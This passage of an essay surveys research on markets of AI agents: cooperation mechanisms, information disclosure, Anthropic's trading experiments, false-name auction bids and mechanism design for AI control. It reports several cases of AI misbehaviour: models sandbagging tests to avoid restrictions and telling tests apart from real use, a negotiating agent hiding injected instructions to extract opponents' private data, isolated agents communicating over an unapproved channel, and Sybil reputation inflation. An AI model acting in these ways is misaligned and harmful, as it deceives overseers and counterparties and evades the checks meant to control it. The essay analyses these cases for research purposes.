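A model's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The researchers started with equal shares and ran this process for 1,000 steps.

| Rules | Welfare with equal shares | Welfare after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
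| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the process drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated with any regularity in one-shot dilemmas. The process favoured models that could cooperate and still do well against the others when a mechanism was in place. Early success did not always last. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was second best in the mixed population but second worst at the end.

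These results are hard to attribute to the models or the rules alone. Welfare rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition because the mix of models changed, but the same selection pressure lowered welfare without a mechanism. The rules determined which models benefited their deployers. The ranking of the mechanisms also matters less after deployers have adapted. Contracts were clearly better than repetition for a mixed population, but the two were almost equal once the weaker models had gone.

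Replicator dynamics cannot introduce models that were absent at the start. A deployer could build an agent to exploit a particular mechanism, but Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work. Each combination of models, game and rules had only three runs, so the result of any one match-up is less reliable than the averages, which draw on more than 50,000 decisions.

### What agents know about one another

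A platform can also influence its agents by changing what it tells them. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, kept the models, markets and rules of interaction fixed and varied only this. At the lowest level, each agent knew just its own values. At the coarse level, it also received a rough fact about the others, such as which goods its partner preferred. At the full level, it saw the others' exact values. The researchers tested ten models, mainly by letting copies of the same model deal with one another, and measured how much of the greatest possible total gain the agents achieved:

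| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auction** | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| **Auction** | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| **Auction** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| **Trade** | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| **Trade** | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| **Trade** | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| **Trade** | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price. The auctioneer paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

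Knowing each other's exact limits can keep a buyer and a seller from making a profitable trade. Suppose the buyer values an item at 10 and the seller's cost is 4. If both name the same price, anywhere from 4 to 10, neither can gain by changing it, so every such price is an equilibrium. An agent that knows the other's limit knows how much it might demand, but not which price the other will name. If the seller asks for 9 and the buyer bids 5, they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 6. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit has more reason to stay close to its own. Erdogan and colleagues found that full information led agents to demand more, and that profitable trades failed as a result.

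In the trade setting, two agents exchanged quantities of two resources in up to eight messages. Full information helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna find better exchanges. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly the best exchanges without it, and exact values led it to make more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total gain. One conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 shows both effects. When the agents knew only their own values, they swapped one unit for one and achieved half of the possible total gain. When they knew each other's preferred resource, they swapped two for two and achieved all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units for one, and the total gain fell to 75% of what was possible.

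For the models in the table, information affected results more than the choice of model did in auctions, but less in trade. The three models tested in auctions were within three points of one another under coarse information, and full disclosure lowered each one's result by 19 to 35 points. In trade, models given the same information differed by up to 29 points, while disclosure changed each one's result by 7 to 14 points.

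The researchers also studied a buyer and a seller bargaining over one item. Any price both sides accept produces the same total gain, so they scored how evenly the two sides divided it. An equal split scores 1, failing to agree scores 0, and a deal in which one side takes 95% of the gain scores 0.19. Full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 and lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. A low average can result from lopsided deals as well as failures to agree, so it doesn't measure lost welfare.

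A platform could not easily offer full disclosure, because it would first have to get truthful reports of each deployer's exact values, which is the usual problem of private types. Coarse information is easier to obtain and was often better for the group.

Knowing more about the other side may not help an agent negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents their partner's preferences in negotiations over several terms. These agents understood the preferences early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They often conceded what the other side wanted without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

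### Stronger agents in a real market

The experiments described above used invented payoffs. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. For a week in December 2025, the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees.

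Four copies of the market ran at the same time. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants exchanged the goods afterwards.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one market, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

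Models were randomly assigned, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of people who had chosen their own. But the price estimates cover only items that sold, and agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its bargaining skill.

The owners of weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku almost identically for fairness. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Replicator dynamics assumes that deployers switch to models that earn more, but people who can't tell they are losing money may not switch.

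### Who paid for the better prices

A price divides the gain from a trade without adding to it. If a seller's agent gets $2.68 more for an item, the buyer pays $2.68 more, so Opus's price advantage was a transfer from the other party.

The two advantages also nearly cancel out. If buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price rises by only $0.23. Suppose the better model costs an extra dollar per deal. Each side would gain by upgrading, whatever the other did, but if both upgraded, both would be worse off. The same kind of trap arises with company 2's pricing tool in the agent design game.

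The extra deals may have created new value, since people normally trade only when both sides benefit, or Opus agents may have reached sellers first and made purchases that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Counting all deals in a market avoids this problem. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were in the real market, which had only Opus agents. The other three averaged 199, even though about half of the agents in two of them were Haiku. These totals give no sign that stronger agents increased trade overall, although four markets are too few to rule it out. Some deals also may not create value. For example, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

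Other bargaining experiments have the same ambiguity. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated online businesses and negotiated with suppliers. The share of the bargaining range that an agent kept varied by 0.204 between models but by 0.051 between six types of supplier behaviour. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. The models therefore differed mostly in the prices they paid, and their savings came at the suppliers' expense.

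Yale University announced a similar comparison in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that the comparison covers five leading models and examines which does best when two agents bargain, and why. The announcement did not name the models or the winner. *PieArena* (2026), also from Yale, uses cases from business-school negotiation courses and finds that several models match or exceed top students. Winning such contests is valuable to a deployer, but whether it benefits anyone else depends on the kind of negotiation.

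When a negotiation covers several terms, better agents can create value by trading terms that matter less to them for terms that matter more. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that models rarely take full advantage of such trades. They almost always reached a deal, typically within seven rounds, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3, far below what was possible. GPT-5.4 scored 35.6, and two open-weight models scored 25.1 and 22.9. A better model may therefore improve social welfare more when negotiating many terms than when haggling over a single price.

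*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though the others often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned about the same in total, but the language models traded more conservatively.

### Trading without money

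Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well each agent understood its owner.

Given two of the ten books, an agent put them in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

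Better rules would not have solved that problem. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a well-known rule for exchanges like this one. Each participant points to the owner of the book they want most. The pointers must form at least one circle, and everyone in a circle takes the book they wanted and leaves. The others repeat this with the remaining books. If the participants have strict rankings, none of them can gain by misreporting, and no group could do better by trading only among themselves. The rule would make haggling unnecessary, but it relies on reported rankings, and an agent that misjudges 39% of the pairs would report the wrong ones.

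The researchers then reran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did.

### How much instructions matter

In Project Deal, too, instructions seemed to matter little. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect. Buyers who gave their agents the same instruction paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was not a significant difference either.

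This doesn't prove that instructions have no effect. Participants chose their own instructions, so people who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimate for buyers is also very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. A better model saved a buyer $2.45, and a saving of that size is well within the interval.

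Project Swap's reruns are better evidence because the researchers set the instructions themselves. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their owners had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one. These concessions made the agents' own negotiating results worse, but they may have been good for the group.

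Prompts can also give an agent a procedure as well as a tone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, the winning entry, NegoMate, instructed its agent to prepare for each negotiation by analysing its role, weighing every issue and deciding when to walk away. An instruction to "negotiate hard", in the words of one Project Deal participant, includes no such procedure. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents in the competition sometimes got strong terms but more often ended without a deal, while warm agents tended to do better.

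Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, hid instructions in its messages that tricked opposing agents into revealing private information. This helped its designer only at the other side's expense. The advantage also depended on the rules, since a platform that filtered out such messages would remove it.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a model's bargaining advantage also depends on its opponent and isn't a fixed property of the model. It matched GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max against one another in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. When two copies of GPT-5.2 bargained, for example, the buyer got 37.9% of the gains. Because both agents had the same tendencies, that share doesn't show how GPT-5.2 does as a buyer in general.

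### An experiment that would separate the effects

Changing the rules in CoopEval had large effects on welfare. Stronger models in Project Deal mostly produced private gains, and the trade results of Erdogan and colleagues are the clearest evidence among these studies that the choice of model can also change total welfare. This evidence suggests that a platform facing a social dilemma should start with its rules, while a deployer negotiating a price should start with its model. But no study has yet measured how the model and the rules each affect private gains and total welfare in the same market.

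Such an experiment could run on a platform like Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where agents for customers and businesses negotiate and trade. The experimenters would assign every participant a private value for each good, so they could calculate the gain from every trade. They would create several hundred separate markets and randomly assign each a set of rules, such as free haggling, a clock auction or bargaining with a mediator. They would also randomise whether none, half or all of the agents in each market run on a strong model.

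Let $W_0$ be the average total gain in markets with only weak models and $W_1$ the average in markets with only strong ones. The new value from better models is $W_1 - W_0$ under any given rules. The private advantage is the difference between what strong and weak agents earn in the half-and-half markets. If the private advantage is large and $W_1 - W_0$ is close to zero, stronger agents only take more from weaker ones. The effect of the rules is the change in total gain between two sets of rules with the same mix of models. If $W_1 - W_0$ shrinks under better rules, good rules can substitute for good models. The clock auction did this for older models that bid badly in sealed second-price auctions.

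In the first stage, the experimenters would assign instructions at random. In the second, deployers would see their results and could change their models and prompts, writing their own instructions. Some deployers should also be free to build agents designed to exploit the rules. CoopEval did not include such agents.

Even then, the answer would depend on how much one changes the model and the rules. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 is a bigger step than replacing one recent model with another, and introducing enforceable contracts is a bigger step than hiding a few numbers. The experimenters should therefore report what each change costs and who pays for it. For example, a platform might find that a clock auction raises the total gain as much as giving every participant a stronger model, but that the auction needs one software update while the stronger models add a charge to every deal.

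## Who can set and enforce the rules?

A platform that adopts a clock auction binds only the agents that trade there, and only if it can enforce its rules. Proofs in mechanism design usually assume that the designer can tell participants apart, knows every move open to them and follows the rules it has announced. These assumptions are often roughly true among people, because a person can't be duplicated and a court can find them. They are less reliable for AI agents, which a deployer can copy, rename or delete in seconds.

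### One bidder under two names

In the earlier VCG auction of two blocks of computing time, each winner pays for the harm it causes the other bidders by taking part. Company A values the pair at 10 and a single block at nothing. Its only rival is now company D, which values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 8. D can't gain by any bid in its own name, because to win it would have to bid more than 10 and then pay 10 for a pair it values at 8.

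But D can enter two agents under different names and have each bid 10 for a single block. Their reported total of 20 beats A's 10, so both win:

| Winner | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D's first name** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **D's second name** | 10 | 10 | 0 |

D wins both blocks and pays nothing, because the bid under either name alone matches A's. The provider loses 8 in revenue, and the blocks go to the company that values them less.

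Using false names can also lose D money. If another company had bid 9 for a single block, each of D's names would have paid 9, and D would have spent 18 on blocks worth 8 to it. D therefore has to forecast its rivals' bids, which VCG was supposed to make unnecessary for the agent designer. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) also gives examples of profitable and harmful attacks.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if honest bidding under a single name is a dominant strategy. They prove that no false-name-proof auction of several goods can always give the goods to those who value them most.

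Suppose such an auction existed. Two small companies each value one block at 10, and a large company values the pair at 12. The small companies must win. Each pays at most about 2, because if it valued its block at just over 2, it would still have to win, at a price no higher than that value. A company with a value of 10 could get the same price by making the same bid.

If one medium-sized company that values each block at 10 replaces the small companies, it could pose as the two of them, so the auction can't charge it more than about 4 for both blocks. If it instead values each block at only 5, the large company should win, by 12 to 10. But the medium-sized company can claim to value each block at 10, get both for about 4 and gain about 6, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy.

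Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is false-name-proof in markets where a group of bidders never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. Auctions of identical blocks meet this condition if nobody values a second block more than the first, but A's all-or-nothing demand violates it.

The provider could instead always sell the two blocks as one bundle, at the second-highest bid. A second bid from D could then only raise the price. But B and C, who value single blocks at 7 and 6, could never win together, even though serving them would create more value than serving A. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents an auction that resists false names and achieved higher welfare in simulations than always selling one bundle, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient result.

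Auctions that resist false names may even produce less social welfare than auctions that tolerate them. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* notes that false-name-proof auctions tend to have low social welfare. It also cites a result that VCG achieves a reasonable share of the possible welfare in equilibria without randomisation, even when bidders use false names. That result assumes that bidders know one another's values and limits what those values can be.

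### Tying agents to their deployers

When rules count participants, an agent can gain influence by using several identities. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that inflates the reputation of one of its identities by using three others to report good experiences with it. The same method could swing a vote on which mediator or contract to adopt. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could confirm only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but giving each agent a vote would give some people far more votes than others.

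Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared technical systems outside the agents to deal with such problems. They compare training an agent to teaching someone to drive, and this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. One part, identity binding, would verify the identity of a person or company and link them to an agent, as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only when someone needs legal recourse. Agent IDs would also distinguish running copies of the same agent, and could connect the sub-agents that a copy creates.

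With identity binding, the cloud provider could treat D's two agents as one bidder. D might still bid through a subsidiary or a friend, so binding only makes a second name more expensive. In the example, a second name is worth 8 to D, so to deter D it must cost more than 8, including any penalty D expects to pay.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest proof of personhood for schemes that give every human user a share. A credential, based on an iris scan or on other verified people vouching for the user, would show that an account belongs to a unique human. Such a credential is more useful for an equal handout than for an auction among companies.

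Work on standards for identifying agents has begun. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent can't be identified by its behaviour, because the same prompt may lead to different actions. Standards groups mostly treat agents as software processes and issue them cryptographic credentials, and one scheme adds a credential for the agent's human or corporate owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that earlier systems established that an agent was valid and could be located, but not which human was liable for it. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise concludes that identifiable operators have to be held accountable, because agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured.

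Chan and colleagues warn that identity systems, by reducing anonymity, could deter whistleblowers and expose users to attack. Certificates for agents are also only as reliable as the certifier. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and one study found the certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### When the designer doesn't know what an agent wants or can do

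Knowing who owns an agent doesn't reveal its aims or abilities. An auctioneer doesn't know the bidders' values, but it hands over the goods and collects the money itself, so bidders have no instructions to disobey. AI agents can disobey because they act themselves, for example by writing code, placing trades and sending messages. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to such agents. In its model, the designer is uncertain about an agent's type, which includes its preferences, its information and the actions it can take.

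In this model, the agent reports a type, and the mechanism recommends a plan and attaches rewards or prohibitions to actions. The agent then learns something about the situation and acts. The rules have to secure honesty and obedience jointly, not just separately, because an agent may lie in order to disobey. For instance, it may pose as incapable of harm to gain access that it then misuses.

Leaving out random recommendations, let $a_t(s)$ be the action recommended to type $t$ after it observes $s$, let $\theta$ be the true situation, and let $r$ be the reward. The condition is

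$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[u_t(a_t(s),\theta) + r(t,a_t(s),\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[u_t(d(s),\theta) + r(\hat t,d(s),\theta)\big]$$

for every type $t$, every type $\hat t$ that it can pass for, and every plan $d$ that it is able to carry out.

A "report" can be anything the agent does before the designer decides how to treat the agent, such as how it performs on a test, what it says in an interview or how it behaves during a trial period. Using behavior as the report limits how the agent can lie. It can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability.

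Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. If a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, then so can a direct mechanism in which the agent reports its type honestly and obeys the mechanism's recommendation. The proof follows the classical one, except that the direct mechanism also recommends what an agent of the reported type would have done under the original one. It requires that an agent able to pass for another type can send every message that type could send.

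The principle covers only partial implementation. Bergemann and colleagues leave full implementation, which might deter collusion among agents, to later work.

### When asking the agent helps

Whether a designer benefits from asking depends on how capability and bias are related. Suppose an agent rents servers for a company. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and only the agent learns it. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the number rented and the right number. The agent wants to rent $b$ more servers than the right number, and the company can only limit how many it rents.

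If the company knew $b$, its best limit would be $1{,}000 - b$. The limit would then bind whenever the right number was above $1{,}000 - 2b$, and it would equal the average right number in those cases. Now suppose half of all agents are basic and can run at most 800 servers, while the other half are advanced and can run 1,000:

| | Agent | Excess it wants | Best limit if the company knew the type | Best limit if it must ask |
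|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced agents less biased** | basic | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| | advanced | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| **Advanced agents more biased** | basic | 100 | 800 or more | 708 |
| | advanced | 400 | 600 | 708 |

Asking works perfectly when advanced agents are less biased. An advanced agent that deliberately underperformed on the test would lower its own limit from 900 to 600. A basic agent would prefer the higher limit but can't pass the test.

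When advanced agents are more biased, the company wants to limit them more tightly, but they could avoid the tighter limit by failing the test on purpose. The limit therefore can't fall as the score rises. The company's best option is to set a single limit of about 708 for every agent, which doesn't require a test.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If agents of middling capability are the most biased, testing partly helps, because the company can still relax the limit for the most capable agents. But the designer needs to know in advance how bias varies with capability, and nobody has established this for agents on the market.

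The model also assumes that agents behave as if they expect their scores to affect their permissions. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models distinguished tests from real use well above chance, and underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that selection could produce the same pattern without strategic reasoning, because developers retrain models they catch misbehaving but leave undetected misconduct uncorrected.

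A developer has an advantage over an ordinary mechanism designer because rewards in training are numbers, which can be as large as the developer likes and need no budget. Bergemann and colleagues show that if several agents hold different beliefs about one another, a designer can in principle secure any outcome by scoring what each agent says about the others. They present this result as a benchmark because it depends on fine details of the agents' beliefs.

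A platform that deals with other companies' agents can't change their training rewards, but it can control their access. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. Over time, the prospect of wider authorisation can reward good behaviour.

### Agents that don't serve their deployers

A fine on company A influences A's agent only if the agent cares about A's money, or about something else that A controls. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that this condition may fail even inside one company, when a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents. Each agent has seen things that the supervisor hasn't (hidden information), and the supervisor can't observe all of the agent's work (hidden action). The agency loss is the difference between what the principal,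 here the supervisor, wanted and what it gets.

The standard remedy is to pay for results. In the paper's example, a gold mine yields 2,000 in a good year and 500 in a bad one. The probability of a good year is 2/3 if the worker makes an effort and 1/3 otherwise. With a fixed wage of zero, the worker shirks and the owner expects 1,000. A bonus of 100 for a good year makes effort worthwhile for the worker, and the owner then expects about 1,433.

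A deployer can watch an AI agent more closely than an employer can watch a miner, since it can record every message and tool call. But the paper points out that checking these records is expensive, that a model's parameters are hard to interpret, and that its explanations may not match the reasoning behind its actions. What would count as a bonus is also less clear for a language model than for a miner. Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI's "preferences" as whatever its choices consistently favour, and expect commercial pressure to make those choices more consistent. Incentives will work poorly on an agent whose choices are inconsistent.

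Rules for markets of AI agents have to influence both the deployers and the agents themselves. Liability gives deployers a reason to supervise their agents, but it prevents harm only if deployers are able to supervise them.

### Moves outside the rules

A proof of truthfulness compares honest play with every other move the designer listed as possible. False-name bidding defeats VCG because it was not listed, and capable agents may find other moves that designers left out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through a channel their evaluators had not approved.

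A designer can punish unwanted moves or make them impossible. Blocking a move, unlike fining the agent for it, doesn't require estimating what the agent gains, but the designer has to control the point the action must pass through.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* proposes such a control point for buildings. A verifier would use a physical model of the building to check agents' commands before they reach the equipment, and would block any that broke the rules. Its control would still be incomplete, because it can block a command that would overheat a flat but can't prevent a heatwave from doing so. If it checks requests one at a time, agents have reason to claim shared capacity before others do, so it also needs a rule for dividing that capacity. And because the verifier's model can be wrong, someone has to audit it and hear appeals.

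Controlling access to computing power is another possible way to enforce rules, because no agent can run without it. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people affected by an agent take part in decisions about it, and that a signed compute licence enforce each decision. The hardware that would check these licences is still at the prototype stage. The scheme also applies to a particular deployer, so it cannot constrain deployers that stay outside it.

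### Who makes the rules now

Platforms have the most direct power over agents. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), the platform that hosts a group of agents decides what they may do, what they see, how disputes are resolved and how violations are penalized. Independent agents that meet on the open internet have no such common rules.

Protocol makers determine how agents can communicate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents with one another, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them with tools and data. These resemble the standards that Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined engineers agreeing on, except that individual companies launched them. A protocol can require a message to carry a credential, but somebody else has to penalise a sender who lies.

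Developers set rules through training and through the conditions for releasing a model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a policy that ties deployment to a model's measured capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues analyse these policies as mechanisms. Governments have started setting rules more recently. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists Singapore's governance framework for AI agents and an initiative on agent standards that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in February 2026.

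Nobody in this list governs the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, say the likely result is a "sandbox economy" that emerges by accident and is highly permeable, so trouble among the agents can easily spread to the human economy. They compare the danger to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse. No single actor can make the agent economy less permeable, so the participants would have to solve a collective action problem. This is a problem for mechanism design because the participants would need to cooperate before they have the rules that are meant to make them cooperate.

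Their proposals include open standards for communication, legal rules that can hold a group of agents liable as a single entity, and trials of small agent economies under regulators' supervision. Automated overseers would watch transactions and freeze suspicious ones, a second automated layer would gather evidence, and human experts would judge the hardest cases. Regulators might even ban transactions with unregistered agents.

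Tomašev and colleagues suggest allocating shared resources, such as computing time, through auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed judging such an auction by an envy test, which it passes if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid better with the same budget. In Anthropic's Project Deal, stronger agents got better prices even though budgets were equal.

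### The rule-setter is a player too

The main objection to relying on rule-makers is that they have payoffs of their own. In a second-price auction with bids of 10 and 7, for example, the winner should pay 7, but a seller who sees the bids can easily invent a rival bid of 9.99 and collect that instead. This false-name bidding by the auctioneer removes the reason to bid honestly. Mechanism design rules it out by assuming that the designer commits to the rules.

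A platform can also follow its published rules but choose rules that favour itself. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a shopping platform that hosts two of three products and earns commission only on those two. The platform decides which products to host and whether its AI advises customers or buys for them, anticipating how sellers will set prices in response. The paper examines which of these designs benefit both the platform and consumers, and which the platform would choose, since it may not choose one that benefits both.

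*CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in simulated marketplaces whose interests conflict with the user's. The marketplaces promote a set of products that never includes the best one for the user. They steer the agent without lying, through the order of results, badges, default selections, late disclosure of part of the price and extra steps. Real platforms may be harder for agents to deal with, because they still use some practices that the benchmark leaves out. Because the conflict is built into the simulation, the benchmark measures how well agents cope with steering, not how often real platforms steer.

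Competition may restrain platforms. A marketplace that cheats can lose its traders, especially if their agents can easily move elsewhere, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want open standards instead of "walled gardens". But *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes how companies can build their work around one provider's protocols and models, and the provider can then charge them more because they depend on it. Traders also need to notice that they are losing out before they will leave for that reason, and people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly didn't notice.

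Another way to restrain the rule-maker is to limit what it can change. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* proposes a higher tier of rules that are harder to amend. A rule belongs in that tier if the worst harm that the parties present could do to others by changing it is greater than the worst harm from being stuck with it. Törnberg recommends recording decisions and allowing independent appeals, but warns that these safeguards can also fail. For example, if evaluators gain authority through past performance, those who already have power may gain more of it.

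### Evidence that would settle the question

Törnberg proposes placing matched populations of agents under different institutional rules, and describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, as one place to do it. Such experiments can show which rules work when someone enforces them, but researchers also have to test whether anyone can enforce them.

A marketplace could pay outside teams to break its rules with false names, hidden communication or any other move they can find. It would randomly vary the strength of identity checks across otherwise similar markets and record what each successful violation earned and cost. If strong checks made violations unprofitable for the best-equipped teams, the designer's assumptions would be accurate enough for that market. If the teams kept finding profitable moves the designer hadn't listed, theorems about the listed moves would offer little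 protection.

For unknown agents, the decisive measurement is how bias changes with capability. Researchers could compare models of different strength on tasks where the right action is known afterwards and the model has no sign that it is being tested. If bias clearly falls as capability increases, that would support giving higher-scoring agents more freedom. If bias rises, that would mean developers' current practice of asking first and setting permissions afterwards is of little use against a model that can sandbag.

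A separate experiment is needed to test how the rule-maker's motives affect traders. Some markets could run under rules chosen by the platform, and others under rules chosen by an independent body or by the traders. If traders gained about as much under the platform's rules, or quickly left platforms that served them worse, competition would be enough to discipline rule-makers. If traders lost money under the platform's rules and stayed, someone would have to design rules for the platform too.
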